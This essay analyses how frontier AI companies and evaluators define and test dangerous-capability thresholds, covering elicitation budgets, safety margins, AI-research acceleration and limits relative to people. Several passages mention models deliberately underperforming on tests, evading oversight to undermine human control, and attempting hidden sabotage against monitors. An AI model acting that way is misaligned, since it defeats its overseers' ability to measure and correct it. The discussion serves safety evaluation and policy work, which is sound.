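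Teams of agents can lose their advantage over single agents when both have the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts, and the single agents did better. Teams became more competitive when a single agent could no longer make good use of everything in its context. If that holds more widely, teams are partly another substitute for memory and would help most on tasks too long for one agent to keep track of.

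An attacker doesn't care whether the benefit comes from teamwork or from spending more, but the difference can save evaluators work. On shorter tasks, they can probably get most of the benefit by giving one agent the whole budget, and build teams only for the longest tasks.

### A threshold needs a date and a budget

*Frontier Lag* argues that if a claim about a model's capability doesn't describe how evaluators elicited that capability, it is really a claim about a testing configuration. Thresholds have the same problem. For example, "can attack a corporate network" has no definite meaning unless the threshold specifies how many tokens and which tools the model may use.

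AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. If the threshold were 20%, the model would cross it at around 14 million tokens. A company that tested with 10 million and a regulator that tested with 20 million would then reach opposite verdicts on the same model, even though neither had made a mistake.

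The date matters because a budget in dollars buys more each year. If the price of tokens halved, an attacker with the same money would gain another 5.4 points without any change to the model. Prices already differ widely between models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest of these models was also the weakest, so price alone doesn't measure the danger. A better measure is Irregular's cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an $85 attempt works one time in ten, each success costs $850, which organized criminals could easily afford.

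A model's abilities can also rise after evaluators have finished testing it, since someone may publish a better scaffold or the developer may keep training the model. AISI tested a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview than the one in its earlier reports, and this version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. It completed one of them, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. The US standards agency NIST later found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Because Kimi K3's weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model, and its users can keep improving its scaffold.

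### The cost of each precaution

Companies can allow for all this by testing with the best available tools, by adding a safety margin, or by retesting on a schedule.

The first option is the most direct. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calls for "the best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The framework treats any single test result as a lower bound. Computing is fairly cheap. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's average cyber run cost about $10, so five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800. Skilled labor costs more. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. A finished attack scaffold is also dangerous if someone steals it.

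Even a serious evaluation can underestimate a model's capabilities if it uses limited tools. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous its open-weight model could become, but admitted that its agents had only basic browser and command-line tools. The agents might have done better with scaffolds that helped them track their progress and delegate work.

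A safety margin covers what evaluators fail to elicit. It costs little, but it puts safeguards on models that may not need them. Suppose a company considers a cyber horizon of 14 hours dangerous and tests only with small budgets. Based on AISI's figures for the best models, it would need a sevenfold margin and have to act at 2 hours. AISI had earlier estimated, also with small budgets, that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the company would act about 13 months earlier than without the margin. If attackers turned out to get no more from the model than the company did, it would have restricted its customers for about a year unnecessarily. Better elicitation reduces the margin a company needs, so money spent on testing can pay for itself.

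A margin can also give a company time to prepare. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended the time-horizon trend six months ahead, using aggressive assumptions, and judged that further development would still pose low risk for the dangers it was considering. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, so a company that wanted six months' notice of a 10-hour threshold would have to start preparing at about 3 hours. METR warned that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, and no margin of reasonable size would cover a large break.

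Retesting avoids guessing about the future, but it leaves gaps between tests. If a company retests every six months and a new scaffold could appear at any time, a model that crosses the threshold will go unnoticed for three months on average. Testing more often requires staff that evaluators don't have. METR already measures some models late and skips others because of limited capacity. It would make more sense to retest when prices fall sharply or someone publishes a much better scaffold, with a fixed schedule as a backstop.

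If a model on the company's own servers does badly on a retest, the company can add safeguards or withdraw it, but if the model's weights are public, the result can only be used to warn the people who might be attacked. Companies should therefore do their most expensive testing, and apply their largest margins, before they publish a model's weights.

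## Which conception the thresholds now in force rely on

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish the thresholds they apply to their own models. The present version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest, but OpenAI was still applying it in August 2026.

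The EU's code of practice leaves companies to write their own risk tiers. To help them, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample text based mainly on the code's safety chapter. A similar METR template includes a cyberattack tier that the code doesn't prescribe.

The table quotes a few words from each threshold and classifies it by what it measures: the outcomes the AI achieves, the help it gives a person, its general ability, or the speed of AI progress.

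| | Danger | Key words | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Help |
| Anthropic | Cyberattacks | (no threshold) | |
| Anthropic | AI research | "double the rate of progress" | Speed |
| OpenAI, High | Biological and chemical weapons | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Help |
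| OpenAI, High | Cyberattacks | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Outcomes |
| OpenAI, High | AI research | like giving each researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Help |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research | a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | Speed |
| Google DeepMind | Biological and similar weapons | "uplift in reference scenarios" | Help |
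| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Help |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Speed |
| METR's sample for the EU code | Cyberattacks | "autonomously execute cyberattacks" on the scale of a nation-state | Outcomes |

All three companies also have a threshold for AI that can do the research itself, and they define it by outcomes. Anthropic's is the ability to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Google DeepMind's is the ability to automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI. "Any" presumably means every such team, but it could be read as at least one, which would be much easier to meet.

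These thresholds rely on the goal-achievement conception. A threshold for help measures what a person achieves with the model, and a threshold for speed measures what a whole company achieves with it. None of them depends on how efficiently a model learns, how it scores on a general factor or how well it predicts text. System B, which learns fast but knows little, would probably cross none of them until someone taught it something dangerous. System A would probably come closest to the biological thresholds, and System C to those on AI research.

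One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is closer to the ability factors of human testing. A model reaches it when the company can't rule out that the model would use its "instrumental reasoning abilities" to evade oversight and seriously undermine human control. Anthropic's counterpart depends partly on how people use the system. It covers AI that an organization relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could cross it inside an AI company but not in a business that gives it little access.

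The biological and cyber thresholds use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "sufficient" instead of numbers, so two companies could in good faith draw opposite conclusions from the same trial. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. Whether that is "meaningful" depends on how much of the procedure a company considers. If AI had the same effect on each of five necessary steps, the whole procedure would become about 5.4 times (1.4⁵) as likely to succeed.

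### Knowledge, tools and the year of comparison

All three companies count knowledge toward their thresholds. OpenAI's biological category includes "access to expert knowledge and assistance with laboratory work". Anthropic's second biological threshold, for new kinds of weapon, depends on whether a model can replace "scarce human expertise". A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

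The thresholds discount knowledge that people could get without the model. OpenAI compares the model's help with that of tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year keeps the standard from loosening over time. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of success with 2021 tools, 20% with last year's model and 24% with this year's. The new model adds 19 points to the 2021 figure but only 4 to last year's. If companies compared each model only with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could make novices dangerous without any model crossing a threshold. However, a fixed baseline gets harder to test against each year, because evaluators can't give a control group the internet of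 2021.

When Google DeepMind decides whether the risk from a model over the threshold is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, it may decide that releasing its own model would add little to the danger, even though the model is still over the threshold.

The three companies are less consistent about tools. Google DeepMind seeks to test models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model", and its Critical threshold for biology includes a model connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's biological thresholds refer to "AI systems" without specifying which tools those systems have. None of the thresholds sets a token budget.

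### From fixed tests to judgment

Anthropic's thresholds used to be more specific. Its early policy required evaluators to use 1% of computing on elicitation and to keep a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. One of its benchmarks for autonomy was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. It explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or set off alarms too early, its best tests change often, and the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

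Making that case then became harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, and does not list specific tests that would settle the matter. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge such arguments.

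OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability makes sense, since nobody can enforce a threshold on something unmeasurable, but it also means that a danger can go without a threshold because no good test exists. OpenAI puts several such dangers on a separate research list, including deliberate underperformance on tests and the ability to undermine safeguards.

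OpenAI says that models at its High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and models at its Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

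The framework calls for halting development of a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had noted that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to Critical capabilities and that the framework gave no details of the tests. In August, OpenAI tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent and paused the internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Whether this followed the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. A cautious policy would count it as reaching the threshold, since the most dangerous models may be the hardest to assess.

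Other reviewers have mostly criticized who makes the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's new public risk reports, though they too rest largely on self-reporting. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if one company paused alone, less careful rivals might set the pace of development. GovAI thinks admitting such limits is better than retaining commitments a company won't honor, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

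These criticisms matter more for thresholds on outcomes than they would for a threshold on a benchmark score. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a benchmark, but checking a judgment that a model gives "significant" help requires knowing the tests, the assumed attacker and the reasoning.

### A low general score as an exemption

Full tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive, and a small developer with a weak model may not need them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such developers. Its first stage uses cheap tests, and a model avoids the second stage only if it meets all three of these conditions:

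1. It scores below set limits on every general benchmark in a list, such as school knowledge, mathematics and programming. The developer sets the limits below the best scores of early 2024.
2. It scores well below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on cheap tests related to particular dangers. One is a set of questions about laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%.
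3. Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any condition, the developer has to test directly for dangerous capabilities. For biological weapons, this might mean a trial with novices.

The template doesn't average the general scores, so several weak results can't offset a strong one. The other two conditions protect against the main weakness of any general measure, which is that it can miss a specialist that does poorly at everything else. But the third covers only biology and chemistry. A model trained mostly on software exploits could fail at school knowledge and mathematics, and only the inexpensive cyber test could then prevent its exemption.

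The exemption rests on an inference from what the model failed to do in cheap tests to what it can't do in the world. The inference would also break down in other circumstances:

- The model may have scored low because it refused to answer, had poor tools or underperformed deliberately. These faults would affect the general and the specific tests together, so passing both would be less reassuring than it seems.
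- Someone may improve the model afterwards, especially if its weights are public.
- The developer may let the standard rise with the frontier. The template uses early 2024 as its example. If a developer changed this to "a year behind the best models", the limit would go up every year, though making a pathogen would be no harder than before.

The first stage is therefore good evidence about an ordinary, weak, general-purpose model whose developer keeps control of it. METR also has developers forecast how much more training would take the model over the limits, so that the second stage doesn't surprise them.

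Similarly, when Google DeepMind updates a frontier model, it uses general benchmark scores to help decide whether the new version needs a full set of danger tests. This use is safer than METR's because the company has already tested an earlier version of the model and may add quick versions of the danger tests. In both cases, general scores determine only which models get tested, and no company uses them to decide that a model is dangerous.

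### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Thresholds on AI research contain numbers, probably because companies can observe their own research. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires the company to "observe or expect" progress in AI's overall capabilities at twice the earlier rate, and it must be plausible that automating research accounts for much of the increase. The earlier rate is either the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI or the fastest rate it had seen without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is higher.

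Anthropic uses "double" to mean two years' progress in one. Suppose computing and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold requires a factor of about 81 in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if human-driven progress slowed by half and AI made up the difference. AI would be doing a great deal of the work, but the overall rate of progress would stay the same. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady rate gives less reason to expect. It admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

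In the autumn, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Zinner, it warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next amendment, on November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, a judgment based on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR based this on well-specified tasks and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup.

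An outside evaluator found a doubling in current data while Anthropic relied on a forecast, possibly because they were measuring different things. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI's overall capabilities. Suppose progress is now twice as fast on well-specified tasks but only 1.3 times as fast on tasks that require judgment. If the two count equally, the overall rate is 1.65 times the old one. Whether the threshold has been met then depends on how much weight judgment gets, and therefore on how capability is defined.

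A good reason to act on expectations is that a company waiting for several new models to confirm a doubling may find that the faster models are already building their successors. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a result. Even METR's readers couldn't check much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The forecast led Anthropic to judge itself more strictly, which counts in its favor, although news of rapid progress may also appeal to investors.

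The other companies' wording would have given different results. Google DeepMind's threshold requires that AI "has been used" to speed up development and has accelerated progress, so an expected acceleration wouldn't meet it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for speed requires a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months, so a doubling would fall far short.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls that figure too permissive. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't define "several months" or a generation of models, and that when the company assessed GPT-5.5 for its three main dangers, it used external evaluators for all of them except self-improvement. The post proposes halting development when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon on METR's measure exceeds two months.

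That would be clearer, but probably not measurable. Two months of full-time work is about 333 hours. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, models would go from 27-hour tasks to 333-hour tasks in about 13 months. Timing two people on each of fifty tasks of that length would take about 33,000 hours of skilled labor. The demand for an independent evaluator is easier to meet, and meeting it would improve any of the three companies' thresholds.

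Anthropic's policy links its threshold to stronger security, comprehensive records of AI development, tests of the models' alignment and outside review of its risk reports, but meeting the threshold didn't oblige the company to stop. The rule on outside review is awkward to apply. Review is compulsory if a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. But the threshold concerns speed, and the November decision was about the company's overall progress rather than any particular model, so neither identifies which model needs the safeguards.

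On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Limits relative to people

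On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of threshold in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Companies would have to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared, or cautious companies will fall behind.

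The proposal contains no number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it also doesn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal suggests measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, and calls this OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But an IQ ranks a person among other people, and perplexity has no human reference group. A model's perplexity on OpenAI's code could show how far the model is above people only if people predicted the same code, and even then only how far above them it is at prediction.

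US policy is even vaguer. An executive order of September 29, 2026 equates "super intelligence" with AI in general, so the term covers a spelling checker as well as the model that proved a famous theorem. A definition this broad may be adequate for deciding which officials are responsible for AI policy, but it can't mark a level at which stronger safeguards begin.

Any limit set relative to people must also specify which people. Suppose an average adult can solve 20% of a set of problems, an expert 60%, and an expert using AI 85%. A model working alone solves 80%, and the rule is that AI may score at most 25 points higher than people.

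| Comparison | People's score | Model's lead | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 20% | 60 points | No |
| Expert | 60% | 20 points | Yes |
| Expert using AI | 85% | −5 points | Yes |

For most dangers, experts are a more relevant comparison than average adults, but a threshold based on experts would differ by field. AI already beats nearly all experts at some kinds of mathematics, while its usefulness in a laboratory is much less certain.

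Comparing AI with experts who use AI would make the limit almost meaningless. An expert with access to the model can copy its answers, and so should do at least as well as the model alone. A better model would also raise the experts' score, so it would never get far ahead of them. Landymore quotes Altman as saying that the limits can increase "as human capabilities grow". If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, which the quote leaves unclear, progress in AI would loosen the limits on it.

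The company thresholds avoid part of this problem by naming a comparison group for each danger. Anthropic compares AI with its own research staff and with the world's leading weapons specialists. OpenAI measures the effect on its researchers against their 2024 baseline, so the gains they have since made with AI count as the model's contribution.

Altman and Brockman come closest to naming a group when they suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The group would then be the people who supervise AI, along with their tools. The limit would still be meaningful if they used AI, provided that the monitoring tools were trustworthy and didn't depend on the model being supervised. Evaluators could directly test whether supervisors can monitor a model by having it attempt hidden sabotage in a simulated company and counting how often they catch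 it. Setting the limit at, say, a 99% detection rate wouldn't require estimating how intelligent the model or people are.
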